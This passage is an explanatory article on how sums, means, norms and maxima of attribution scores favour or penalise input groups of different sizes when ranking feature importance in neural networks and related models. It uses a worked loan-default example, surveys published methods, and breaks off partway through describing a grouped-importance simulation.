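# Comparing feature importance in neural networks when inputs are vectors of different lengths

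## Component scores, groups and the problem of unequal size

Feature importance methods estimate how much each input of a machine-learning model matters to its predictions. For a neural network, most of these methods return one score for every number that enters the network. Many inputs consist of more than one number, and their lengths differ. A person's age needs one number, for example, while a short text may need hundreds. To compare such inputs, the scores for each input must first be combined into one, and the method of combining them can determine which input ranks highest.

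A network that predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan might take three inputs of different lengths, which makes it hard to tell which matters most. The applicant's age is a single number. Region is eight one-hot columns, with a 1 in the column for the applicant's region and a 0 in the others. The written application is an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that a language model computes from the text.

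The network is hypothetical, but its inputs are common in research on credit default. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes early studies that used hand-made measures of borrowers' loan descriptions, such as average word length and the share of misspelt words, and later studies that encoded the descriptions with language models such as BERT. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) reviews the same line of work and finds growing evidence that text adds information about default beyond the usual structured data.

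### Components, groups and baselines

A *component* is one number in the network's input, so the loan network has 73 components. A *group* is the set of components that together encode one input a person would name. Groups do not overlap, and the number of components in a group is its *group size*, written $k$ or $|G|$. The loan network's groups have sizes 1, 8 and 64. A group can also combine columns that have their own names. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives an example from credit scoring, where the number of payments less than three months late and the number more than three months late both belong under past-due payments.

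An *attribution* is a score, often signed, for how much a component or group contributed to one prediction. It needs a point of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attributions relative to a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of information. Its rationale is that when people blame a cause, they implicitly consider what would have happened without it. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for image networks and an all-zero embedding for text.

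An all-zero baseline suits some groups better than others. In the eight region columns, it describes an applicant with no region, which is not a valid input because any real applicant's columns add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero vector is not a valid input for text either, but they use it because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms.

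The choice of baseline can change the scores even in a tiny model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses integrated gradients, a method defined below, to explain the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each component gets a score of 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, although the function and the prediction are the same.

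Many methods aim at *completeness*, the property that all attributions add up to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $\phi_i$ the attribution of component $i$. This property is also called "summation to delta" in some papers and "efficiency" in game theory. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it especially desirable when the output is used as a number and not just to pick the top label, such as when insurance premiums are computed from credit features. A probability of default is another such number.

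### How the scores arise

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one component changes slightly:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used its absolute value to find the pixels that an image classifier responds to most. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by the component's own value:

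$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the component were set to zero. The gradient and this product can rank the same components in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments whose total value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The second investment has the larger gradient (10 against 1.05), but the first has the larger product (\$105,000 against \$10,000). The gradient is the right score for deciding where to put the next dollar, and the product is the right one for explaining where the final capital came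 from.

*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the component has travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Averaging gradients along the line from the baseline to the input handles regions where the function is flat. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, although the output has risen by 1 since the baseline at zero. Integrated gradients assigns the full 1, as completeness requires. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line comes within 5% of the integral. The original argument that a short list of axioms uniquely determines this method has counterexamples.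 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) later gave four sets of axioms that do uniquely determine it within a class of attribution methods.

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ components and $v(S)$ is the output the network would be expected to give when only the components in $S$ are known, then

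$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what component $i$ adds when it joins the components in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore a component's average marginal contribution over all orders. With 73 components there are about $9 \times 10^{21}$ subsets, so software has to approximate the values. Each whole group can also be treated as a single player, which directly gives three values, one for each group.

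Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness but can divide the same total differently. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

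*Permutation importance* works on a table of data with known outcomes. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each applicant receives somebody else's value, and measures how much the network's error grows. In the notation of Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*,

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X_{[j]}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X), Y)\big]$$

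where $L$ is the loss (the measure of error), $Y$ the true outcome, and $X_{[j]}$ the data with component $j$ replaced by an independent draw from the same distribution. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer the ratio of the two losses to the difference: a value of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss, and a value of 1 that it makes no difference. Their definition lets the scrambled variable be a vector, so an analyst may shuffle all 64 text columns as one block.

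### One prediction or a whole dataset

The gradient methods and the Shapley values of Lundberg and Lee explain one applicant's prediction, while permutation importance yields an *importance score*, which measures how much a component or group matters over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call these tasks local and global. (Ancona and colleagues use the same words differently, for small changes around an input and effects measured from a baseline.) An applicant who has been refused a loan needs a local explanation, and a lender deciding whether to keep asking for written applications needs a global one. The two can disagree, since a text that leads to one refusal may matter little across ten thousand applications.

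Covert and colleagues define global importance as predictive power, the amount by which a feature reduces the model's error. Their method, SAGE, computes Shapley values with that reduction as the payoff. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) sorts global methods by whether they can detect that a feature is associated with the outcome by itself, or that it remains associated once all the other features are known.

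Analysts also build importance scores from attributions, and the order of the steps affects the result. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) averages the absolute integrated gradients of each one-hot column over the dataset, then sums these averages across the columns of a categorical feature. For each applicant, only the active column contributes, because a column that holds 0 gets an attribution of 0.

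For additive models, whose output is a sum of one function per feature, *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) instead adds the signed contributions within a group, then takes the absolute value and averages over the data. The paper notes that taking absolute values first would make a group's importance just the sum of its members' importances. If two components always push a prediction in opposite directions by equal amounts, their group scores zero when the signed contributions are added first, but twice the importance of either component when absolute values are taken first.

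### From 73 numbers to three

Each of these methods, applied component by component, gives the loan officer 73 numbers instead of the three they wanted. The formula that turns a group's component attributions into one number is an *aggregation rule*, and researchers have used different ones, often mentioning them only in passing. Simonyan and colleagues scored a pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. Shrikumar and colleagues summed the channels' scores. (They describe Simonyan and colleagues' rule as a Euclidean norm, but the 2013 paper takes a maximum.) The choice does not matter much for pixels, because every pixel has three channels and dividing all the sums by three would not change the ranking.

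The loan network's inputs, however, have different lengths. If all 73 attributions were the same positive number, adding them within each input would give the text a score 64 times that of age, while taking the mean or maximum would give all three inputs the same score. The sum counts group size in full and the mean cancels it, so choosing a rule means deciding how much size matters, knowingly or not. Size may have little to do with the information in the input. An engineer can replace a 64-number embedding with one of 768 numbers without learning anything new about the applicant.

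Published methods include both summing component scores and removing whole groups. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls the sum a natural group attribution because it preserves completeness when the groups cover all components without overlap. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) sums integrated gradients within one-hot groups in its emergency-medicine data, but for SAGE and permutation tests it removes whole groups, so there are no component scores to combine.

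*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) explains models that read documents through text, layout and image. It adds up the scores in each group, then multiplies the total by the smallest group's size divided by the group's own size, so that larger groups do not gain importance from their feature counts alone. A word that the model splits into three tokens has its total divided by three. In the loan network, where the smallest group is age, the same rule would divide the region's total by 8 and the text's by 64.

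Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose of the ranking is clear. A lender deciding whether to drop the written application wants to know how much the whole input contributed. Size does not distort that measure, because if 64 small effects add up to a large one, the text did matter that much. The lender can either add up the component scores or measure the effect of the whole group directly. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they studied, the summed scores match the effect of removing any set of components only when the model behaves linearly. For one-hot columns, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception that adding up Shapley values recovers the value of the original categorical feature.

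An engineer who has to store and process every number may instead ask *how much the input contributed per component*. A 64-number embedding that contributes only twice as much as age, a single number, scores poorly on this measure, and the engineer might try a shorter one. The measure shows how efficiently an encoding uses its components, so the result changes when the encoding does.

Someone auditing the network may want to know whether an input has one strong component, rather than its total or average importance. A single region column that pushes applicants towards refusal matters even if the other seven columns do almost nothing and lower the average. The strongest component of the embedding is harder to interpret, because each of its 64 numbers usually doesn't correspond to a named feature.

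## How sums, averages, norms and maxima change with group size

Suppose an attribution method has scored the $k$ components of one group for one prediction, which gives the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$. Seven simple aggregation rules can turn them into one number:

- The *signed sum*, $\sum_i \phi_i$, lets opposite effects cancel.
- The *absolute sum*, $\sum_i |\phi_i|$, also known as the L1 norm, ignores signs.
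- The *signed per-component mean*, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \phi_i$, divides the signed sum by group size.
- The *absolute per-component mean*, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i |\phi_i|$, divides the absolute sum by group size.
- The *L2 norm*, $\sqrt{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length of the list of scores. Squaring removes the signs and gives large scores extra weight.
- The *root mean square*, $\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \phi_i^2}$, is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{k}$.
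- The *maximum*, $\max_i |\phi_i|$, keeps only the strongest component.

The two signed rules can return a negative number, so a ranking by importance uses the absolute value of the result. All seven rules then agree when a group has one component. In larger groups, the maximum never exceeds the L2 norm, which never exceeds the absolute sum.

Most of these rules are in current use. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* uses the signed sum and puts any components outside the named groups into a residual group. Saifullah and colleagues multiply the signed per-component mean by a constant, the size of the smallest group, which produces the same ranking as the mean. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of features in patient data, uses the absolute per-component mean. It averages each feature's absolute Shapley values over held-out patients, then averages the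 results within each group.

Research on language models has tried several rules for turning the gradient vector of a word's embedding into one score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists earlier papers that used the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the mean absolute value or the plain mean. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives formulas for both the absolute mean and the L2 norm. As with pixels, all the groups have the same size, so the L1 norm and the absolute mean always rank words identically. The L2 norm can produce a different ranking. For example, (3, 0, 0, 0) has a smaller L1 norm than (1, 1, 1, 1), 3 against 4, but a larger L2 norm, 3 against 2.

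### Growth in three simple cases

How a rule responds to group size depends on what the extra components contain. Three extreme cases are easy to work out.

In the first, the scores are independent noise: each is a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average size of such a draw is

$$\mathbb{E}|\phi_i| = s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,s$$

The absolute sum adds $k$ of these sizes, so its expected value is $0.80\,ks$. In the signed sum, positive and negative draws partly cancel. The draws are independent, so their variances add up to $ks^2$, and the sum is normal with standard deviation $s\sqrt{k}$ and expected size $0.80\,s\sqrt{k}$. For 64 components, the expected size is about $51s$ for the absolute sum and $6.4s$ for the signed sum. The L2 norm also grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$, because the squares average $s^2$ and add up to about $ks^2$.

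The maximum grows far more slowly. *Exercise 2.11* (2020), a worked solution on the maxima of normal variables, derives an upper bound on its expected value with the leading term $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$. For a closer figure, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws as

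$$(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

A large absolute value can come from either tail, so the largest of $k$ absolute values is close to the largest of $2k$ signed ones. Setting $n = 2k$ gives a maximum of about $1.8s$ for 8 components, $2.6s$ for 64 and $3.4s$ for 768. Replacing a 64-component embedding with a 768-component one would raise the maximum of pure noise by about 30%, while the sum of absolute values would rise twelvefold.

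The other two cases hold the group's total fixed at a positive number $T$. If the total is spread evenly, each component equals $T/k$. Both sums return $T$, the means and the maximum return $T/k$, and the L2 norm returns $\sqrt{k \cdot T^2/k^2} = T/\sqrt{k}$. If one component equals $T$ and the rest are zero, the sums, the L2 norm and the maximum all return $T$, but the means still return $T/k$.

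The table gives each rule's growth, followed by its values at $k = 1$, 8 and 64. The noise column shows the expected size of the score in units of $s$. The other two columns are in units of $T$.

| Rule | Independent noise | Total spread evenly | Total in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $0.80\sqrt{k}$: 0.80, 2.26, 6.38 | constant: 1, 1, 1 | constant: 1, 1, 1 |
| Absolute sum | $0.80k$: 0.80, 6.38, 51.1 | constant: 1, 1, 1 | constant: 1, 1, 1 |
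| Signed per-component mean | $0.80/\sqrt{k}$: 0.80, 0.28, 0.10 | $1/k$: 1, 0.125, 0.016 | $1/k$: 1, 0.125, 0.016 |
| Absolute per-component mean | constant: 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | $1/k$: 1, 0.125, 0.016 | $1/k$: 1, 0.125, 0.016 |
| L2 norm | about $\sqrt{k}$: 0.80, 2.74, 7.97 | $1/\sqrt{k}$: 1, 0.354, 0.125 | constant: 1, 1, 1 |
| Root mean square | nearly constant: 0.80, 0.97, 1.00 | $1/k$: 1, 0.125, 0.016 | $1/\sqrt{k}$: 1, 0.354, 0.125 |
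| Maximum | very slow: 0.80, 1.78, 2.60 | $1/k$: 1, 0.125, 0.016 | constant: 1, 1, 1 |

No rule is constant in all three columns. The absolute mean does not change with the size of a group of pure noise, but it shrinks a real effect to 1/64 of its value when only one of 64 components carries it. The sums preserve that effect but accumulate more noise as the group grows. An analyst who wants a score "independent of size" therefore has to specify which of these cases the groups resemble.

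The dilution can affect later steps of an analysis. *GRASP* turns each group's score $s_g$ into a penalty that discourages a model from using the group, with a raw weight of about $e^{-s_g}$ at its default setting. A single column with importance 1 gets a weight of 0.37. If the same column is grouped with 63 useless ones, the group's score falls to 0.016 and its weight rises to 0.98.

The noise column also depends on independence. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the signed sum becomes

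$$ks^2\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

In a large group, even a weak correlation between scores can make the signed sum much larger. With 64 components and $\rho = 0.1$, its expected size rises from $6.4s$ to about $17s$, while the expected absolute sum stays at $51s$. As the correlation approaches 1, the signed sum grows as fast with group size as the absolute sum does, because the scores nearly always share a sign.

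### The loan network under each rule

The groups of the loan network can mix these cases. Suppose that for one applicant, age scores 0.50. The region group has one column at 0.60 and seven at 0. In the text embedding, 36 components score +0.05 and 28 score −0.05. The seven rules then give:

| Rule | Age ($k=1$) | Region ($k=8$) | Text ($k=64$) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Region |
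| Absolute sum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.20 | Text |
| Signed per-component mean | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.006 | Age |
| Absolute per-component mean | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.05 | Age |
| L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Region |
| Root mean square | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.05 | Age |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | Region |

Each input ranks first under at least one rule. The text input moves from last place under the signed sum to first under the absolute sum. Its positive components add up to 1.80 and its negative ones to −1.40, so they partly cancel in the signed sum, which is 0.40, while the absolute sum is 3.20. Age and region each have components of only one sign, so their scores do not change.

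If the attribution method satisfies completeness, the three signed sums add up to 1.50, the difference between this applicant's prediction and the baseline prediction. The absolute sums add up to 4.30, which does not correspond to any change in the network's output. They measure the total size of the attributions in each group, including positive and negative attributions that cancel in the signed sum. How well the signed sum suits integrated gradients depends on how that method divides credit within a vector.

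Cancellation also makes the signed sum sensitive to sign changes in a few components. If three of the text's negative components turned positive, its signed sum would rise from 0.40 to 0.70 and the text would rank first. If four positive components turned negative, the signed sum would be zero. The absolute sum would stay at 3.20 in both cases. With random signs, the signed sum of 64 scores of size 0.05 has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{64} = 0.40$. The text's signed sum is therefore no larger than random signs would typically produce, although it is still the text's actual contribution to this prediction.

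Age overtakes both other inputs under the absolute mean because the mean divides each input's total by its number of columns. The region's 0.60 is divided by eight, although seven of those columns have zero attribution, and the text's 3.20 is divided by 64. The region's effect on the applicant has not changed. If the engineer merged the seven unused regions into one column, the region's absolute mean would rise from 0.075 to 0.30, while its sum would stay at 0.60.

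The L2 norm gives the same three numbers as the signed sum here only because the text's net effect equals the typical net effect of components with random signs. With 50 positive components and 14 negative ones, the signed sum would be 1.80 and the L2 norm would still be 0.40.

Such reversals also occur in published results. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) reports Shapley values for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each video frame, and each word or number in the question and answers, counted as one feature. The paper gives each input's share of the total twice, once using the sum of its features' absolute Shapley values and once using their mean. For VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset, the video's share was larger than the question's by sum (0.30 to 0.14) but smaller by mean (0.14 to 0.40).

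VideoLLaMA3 received up to 180 frames, so averaging divided the video's total by a large number and lowered its share. The older model InternVideo received only 10 frames, and on the same dataset averaging raised the video's share from 0.20 by absolute sum, the smallest share, to 0.51 by absolute mean, the largest. At least part of the difference between the models comes from how many frames the researchers supplied.

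### When to take the absolute value

The step at which an analyst takes the absolute value can affect a dataset-wide importance score as much as the choice between a sum and a mean.

Let $\phi_{t,i}$ be the attribution of component $i$ in row $t$ of a dataset with $n$ rows. The absolute value can go in four places, and a small example for the R function *collapse_shap* distinguishes most of them. The function adds up signed Shapley values within a group for each row, typically to recombine one-hot columns. The example has three rows and a group of three columns for low, middle and high age. By row, the group's scores are (0.2, 0, 1), (−0.1, 0.2, −1) and (0.1, −0.2, 0). A separate feature, $x$, scores 0.1 in every row.

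The table shows the group's importance in this example for each place, and the expected result for independent noise with 64 components and 10,000 rows.

| Absolute value taken | Formula | Age group in the example | Noise, in units of $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of every score | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\sum_i \lvert\phi_{t,i}\rvert$ | 0.93 | 51 |
| After adding within the group | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\big\lvert\sum_i \phi_{t,i}\big\rvert$ | 0.73 | 6.4 |
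| After averaging over rows | $\sum_i\big\lvert\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \phi_{t,i}\big\rvert$ | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| After both | $\big\lvert\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\sum_i \phi_{t,i}\big\rvert$ | 0.07 | 0.064 |

The three row totals for the age group are 1.2, −0.9 and −0.1. Age strongly affects the first two predictions, but the effects almost cancel when averaged. The feature $x$ has an importance of 0.10 in every version, so the age group ranks far above $x$ when the absolute value is taken before averaging over rows, and below it when the absolute value is taken afterwards.

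Averaging signed scores over rows is usually the wrong way to measure importance. An input that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount would score zero, however large the changes. The signed average measures whether the input tends to raise or lower predictions compared with the baseline.

It is harder to decide whether to take absolute values before or after adding the scores within a group. Both methods give the same result if the components in each row never have opposite signs, as when only the active one-hot column has a non-zero score. Otherwise, the analyst has to decide whether opposite effects within one input should cancel. A lender who can only keep or drop the whole written application has reason to let them cancel, while an engineer who could drop individual components has reason to count them separately.

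Averaging over rows also hides how an effect is distributed. InterpretML's *Group Importances*, a guide to a software library for additive models, shows a model of diabetes data in which body mass index and a blood measurement have nearly equal average absolute contributions, 17.3 and 17.1. The library can also report the gap between a feature's highest and lowest contributions, which is 99 for body mass index and 64 for the blood measurement. Body mass index has the wider gap because it can have a much larger effect on the predictions for a few people.

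An average of zero can also be misleading when the scores being averaged are absolute values. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examined the common practice of averaging absolute Shapley values and discarding features with low averages. They showed that a feature's Shapley value can be zero at every point where data occur even though the function clearly depends on that feature, in which case no aggregation rule can recover the effect from the scores.

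### Group importance in additive models

For additive models, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, use the version in the second row of the table above. The importance of a group $G$ over a training set $\mathcal{T}$ is

$$I_G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \Big|\sum_{i \in G} f_i(t_i)\Big|$$

Here $f_i$ is the curve the model has learned for feature $i$, and $f_i(t_i)$ is that feature's contribution to the prediction for row $t$. In such a model the contributions are known exactly, so no attribution method is needed to estimate them. The same formula works for a neural network if attributions replace the $f_i(t_i)$.

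A group of one feature keeps that feature's ordinary importance, and an empty group has none. The definition also satisfies a triangle inequality:

$$0 \le I_G \le \sum_{i \in G} I_i$$

In each row, the absolute value of a sum of contributions cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values, and this still holds after averaging over rows. A group's score reaches this upper limit only if no row has contributions of opposite sign within the group. Because contributions can cancel, two groups combined can score less than the sum of their separate scores.

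The InterpretML guide computes this score for a model that classifies people by income, using the Adult dataset. A social group of marital status, relationship, race, gender and native country scores 1.28. The upper limit is 1.57, the sum of the five features' importances. If their contributions were independent and normally distributed, the group would score only about 0.89, so the contributions reinforce each other more often than they would by chance. The group outranks age, the strongest single feature, which scores 0.85. Averaging its members' importances instead would give the group 0.31 and rank it below age.

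Bosschieter and colleagues tested the definition on three artificial datasets with a million rows and two features, $x$ and $z$. When $z$ was an exact copy of $x$, the model split the signal equally between them, and the group scored twice as much as either feature. Here a fixed total is spread evenly across the group, so summing the parts recovers the total.

In the next dataset, $x$ and $z$ were independent and had opposite effects, because the outcome was 1 whenever $x$ exceeded $z$. The group scored slightly more than either feature alone and much less than the sum of their scores. Because the features were independent, their contributions cancelled in only some rows. When the researchers made $z$ closely follow $x$, the contributions cancelled in most rows and the group scored less than either feature alone. In a more extreme version, $x$ and $z$ never differed by more than 0.1 on a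 scale from 0 to 10, and the group scored almost zero.

A low group score can therefore mean either that the model ignores the group or that the group's members have strong but opposite effects. Comparing $I_G$ with the sum of the members' importances distinguishes the two cases. For the same reason, adding a feature can lower a group's score, which never happens with the absolute sum, the L2 norm or the maximum. A group can even score higher than the set of all features, as both versions of the paper acknowledge. The first version nevertheless proposed measuring each group's score as a share of the score for all features together, like the share of variance explained in statistics. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2026) no longer recommend this in the journal version.

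The journal version also lets a group include interaction terms, which capture effects that two features have only in combination. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is 1. Neither feature is informative alone, so both curves are flat and a group containing only the two features scores zero. The score becomes positive only if the analyst adds the interaction term to the group.

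### Does the definition stop large groups from gaining?

Both versions of the paper state that having more features does not "artificially inflate" a group's importance. The reason given is that the model centres every curve, so each feature's contributions average zero over the data. Both also list as an advantage that adding useless features leaves a group's importance unchanged, apart from a small error.

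Centring does remove one source of growth. If every contribution had the same positive average, their sum would grow in proportion to $k$ even if the features did nothing to distinguish one row from another. But it does not remove the variation around zero, and that variation accumulates. For independent, normally distributed contributions with equal standard deviation $s$,

$$I_G \approx 0.80\,s\sqrt{k}$$

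Under this definition, a group of 64 such contributions scores 8 times as high as a single one, compared with 64 times under the absolute sum. The definition therefore reduces the advantage of large groups but does not remove it. With correlations of 0.1 between the contributions, the group would score about 22 times as high.

The claim that adding useless features is harmless holds better here, but only when the model has kept their curves almost flat. Suppose a group has one real feature, whose contribution has standard deviation 1, and 63 useless features, whose independent contributions each have standard deviation $s$. The group's score is then $\sqrt{1 + 63s^2}$ times that of the real feature alone. If the model has fitted little of the noise, with $s = 0.05$, the score rises by 8%, whereas the absolute sum would more than quadruple. If it has fitted more, with $s = 0.2$, the score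 rises by 88%.

The square-root growth reflects a real increase in total influence, since 64 small, independent effects move the predictions about eight times as far as one of them does. But the score doesn't measure whether those movements improve the predictions, because its formula doesn't use the outcomes. A group that the model has overfitted therefore gains importance in the same way as a group with many small but real signals.

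This matters for comparisons between groups and single features. In one of the paper's case studies, the researchers predicted depressive symptoms in adolescents from 154 features in nine groups. Five groups scored higher than emotional stability, the strongest single feature. The groups average about 17 features, and 17 independent contributions of equal size would score about four times as high as one of them. Some groups would therefore probably outscore the best single feature even if all their members scored well below it. Because the features in this dataset are correlated, scores can grow faster than the square root of group size if the contributions reinforce each other, or slower if they cancel out.

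Size did not determine the groups' ranking, however. The group of 23 brain-scan features ranked seventh of nine. Life events and trauma ranked first, although only five of its features were among the 20 strongest. Bosschieter and colleagues attribute its rank to many correlated features that each carry a small part of a shared signal.

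## Dividing a group's score by its size

Some researchers correct for group size by dividing each group's score by its number of components. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre made the fullest case for this in *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014). They worked with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, but their theory does not depend on the type of model.

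They start from permutation importance, with all of a group's columns shuffled as one block. This keeps the relationships between the columns inside the group and breaks the group's link with the outcome and with the other inputs. With squared error as the loss, the group's importance is

$$I(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X_{[G]}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

Here $X_{[G]}$ is the data with group $G$ replaced by an independent draw from the same joint distribution. The function $f$ gives the true average outcome for each set of inputs, which is the best prediction under squared error.

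### Twice the variance of the group's part

Suppose that $f$ is the sum of a part that depends only on the group and a part that depends only on the other inputs:

$$Y = f_G(X_G) + f_{\text{rest}}(X_{\text{rest}}) + \varepsilon$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the inputs are. Columns may interact with each other inside the group, but not with columns outside it. Gregorutti and colleagues proved that in this case

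$$I(G) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[f_G(X_G)\big]$$

The proof is short. After shuffling, the error equals $\varepsilon$ plus the change in the prediction, $f(X) - f(X_{[G]})$. Squaring this sum and averaging it gives three terms. The $\varepsilon^2$ term cancels against the error before shuffling, and the cross term is zero because the noise averages zero for any inputs. Only the squared change in the prediction remains. Shuffling the group does not affect $f_{\text{rest}}$, so the change is the difference between two independent draws of $f_G(X_G)$, and the variance of such a difference is twice the variance of one draw. (For a network that only approximates $f$, the cross term need not vanish, so the result is then approximate too.)

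A corollary follows if the group's part is itself a sum of one function per column and the columns are independent. Variances of independent quantities add up, so

$$I(G) = \sum_{i \in G} I(X_i)$$

and the group's importance is the sum of its members' importances. Gregorutti and colleagues then define a normalised score:

$$I_{\text{nor}}(G) = \frac{I(G)}{|G|}$$

Their main reason for dividing is sparsity. If two groups have almost the same importance, an analyst selecting inputs should take the smaller one first, because it gives nearly the same accuracy with fewer inputs. They add that under the corollary's conditions, dividing by $|G|$ amounts to comparing the average importance of the columns in each group.

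The sparsity argument only supports a way of breaking ties. Gregorutti and colleagues derive from it that the divisor should be "an increasing function of group size", which includes functions that grow so slowly that they matter only when two scores are nearly equal. Dividing by the full size can also reverse the order of groups whose scores are far apart. For example, a group of two columns with an importance of 1 would outrank a group of six with an importance of 2.9. In their conclusion, Gregorutti and colleagues call their choice of divisor heuristic and leave the right one as an open question.

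The averaging argument depends on independence. For a linear function with coefficients $\alpha$, the general result is

$$I(G) = 2\,\alpha^{\top} \mathrm{Cov}(X_G)\,\alpha$$

If all $k$ columns have variance 1, coefficient 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the group's importance before division is $2k[1 + (k-1)\rho]$. Each column alone has an importance of 2. With 64 columns and $\rho = 0.1$, dividing by $k$ gives a normalised score of 14.6, more than seven times the average importance of the members. Large groups of correlated columns therefore keep part of their advantage after the division. In simulations with random forests, Gregorutti and colleagues also found that a group's importance exceeded the sum of its members' importances when the columns were positively correlated. The group's importance differed from that sum even for independent columns when the outcome depended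 on products of neighbouring columns.

Gregorutti and colleagues use the normalised score to select inputs. They train a forest, measure its error on validation data, remove the group with the lowest score and repeat until no groups remain. They then keep the model with the lowest validation error. The ranking only sets the order of removal, which limits the harm from a poor divisor, but the procedure never restores a group it removed too early.

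One of their simulations tests this procedure on groups of very different sizes. The input was a curve, described by wavelet coefficients at successively finer levels of detail, each with twice as many coefficients as the one before. The levels with 1, 2, 4 and 8 coefficients were related to the outcome, and the strength per coefficient fell evenly from 0.1 to 0.01 across them. In 100 runs, the procedure almost always kept the first three levels, and it kept the eight-coefficient level 40 times. It almost never kept the levels with 16 to 128 coefficients, which contained only noise.

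The scores ranked the levels by strength per coefficient, but this does not show that dividing helped, because the undivided scores should have produced the same order. In this design, a level's undivided importance depends on the sum of its squared strengths, and those sums also fall from level to level: 0.0100, 0.0098, 0.0064 and 0.0008.

### When the larger group contains more information

Au and colleagues constructed a case in which the two rules disagree. They generated 2,000 observations of eight independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that depends on three of them:

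$$Y = 2X_1 + 2X_3 + 2X_7 + \varepsilon$$

The noise is standard normal. The larger group contains $X_1$ to $X_6$, two of which are useful, and the smaller group contains $X_7$ and $X_8$, one of which is useful. The researchers fitted a random forest of 2,000 trees to half of the observations and scored the groups on the other half, then repeated the experiment 20 times. Their score is a Shapley value that treats each group as one player and uses permutation to measure what the group adds to the model's performance.

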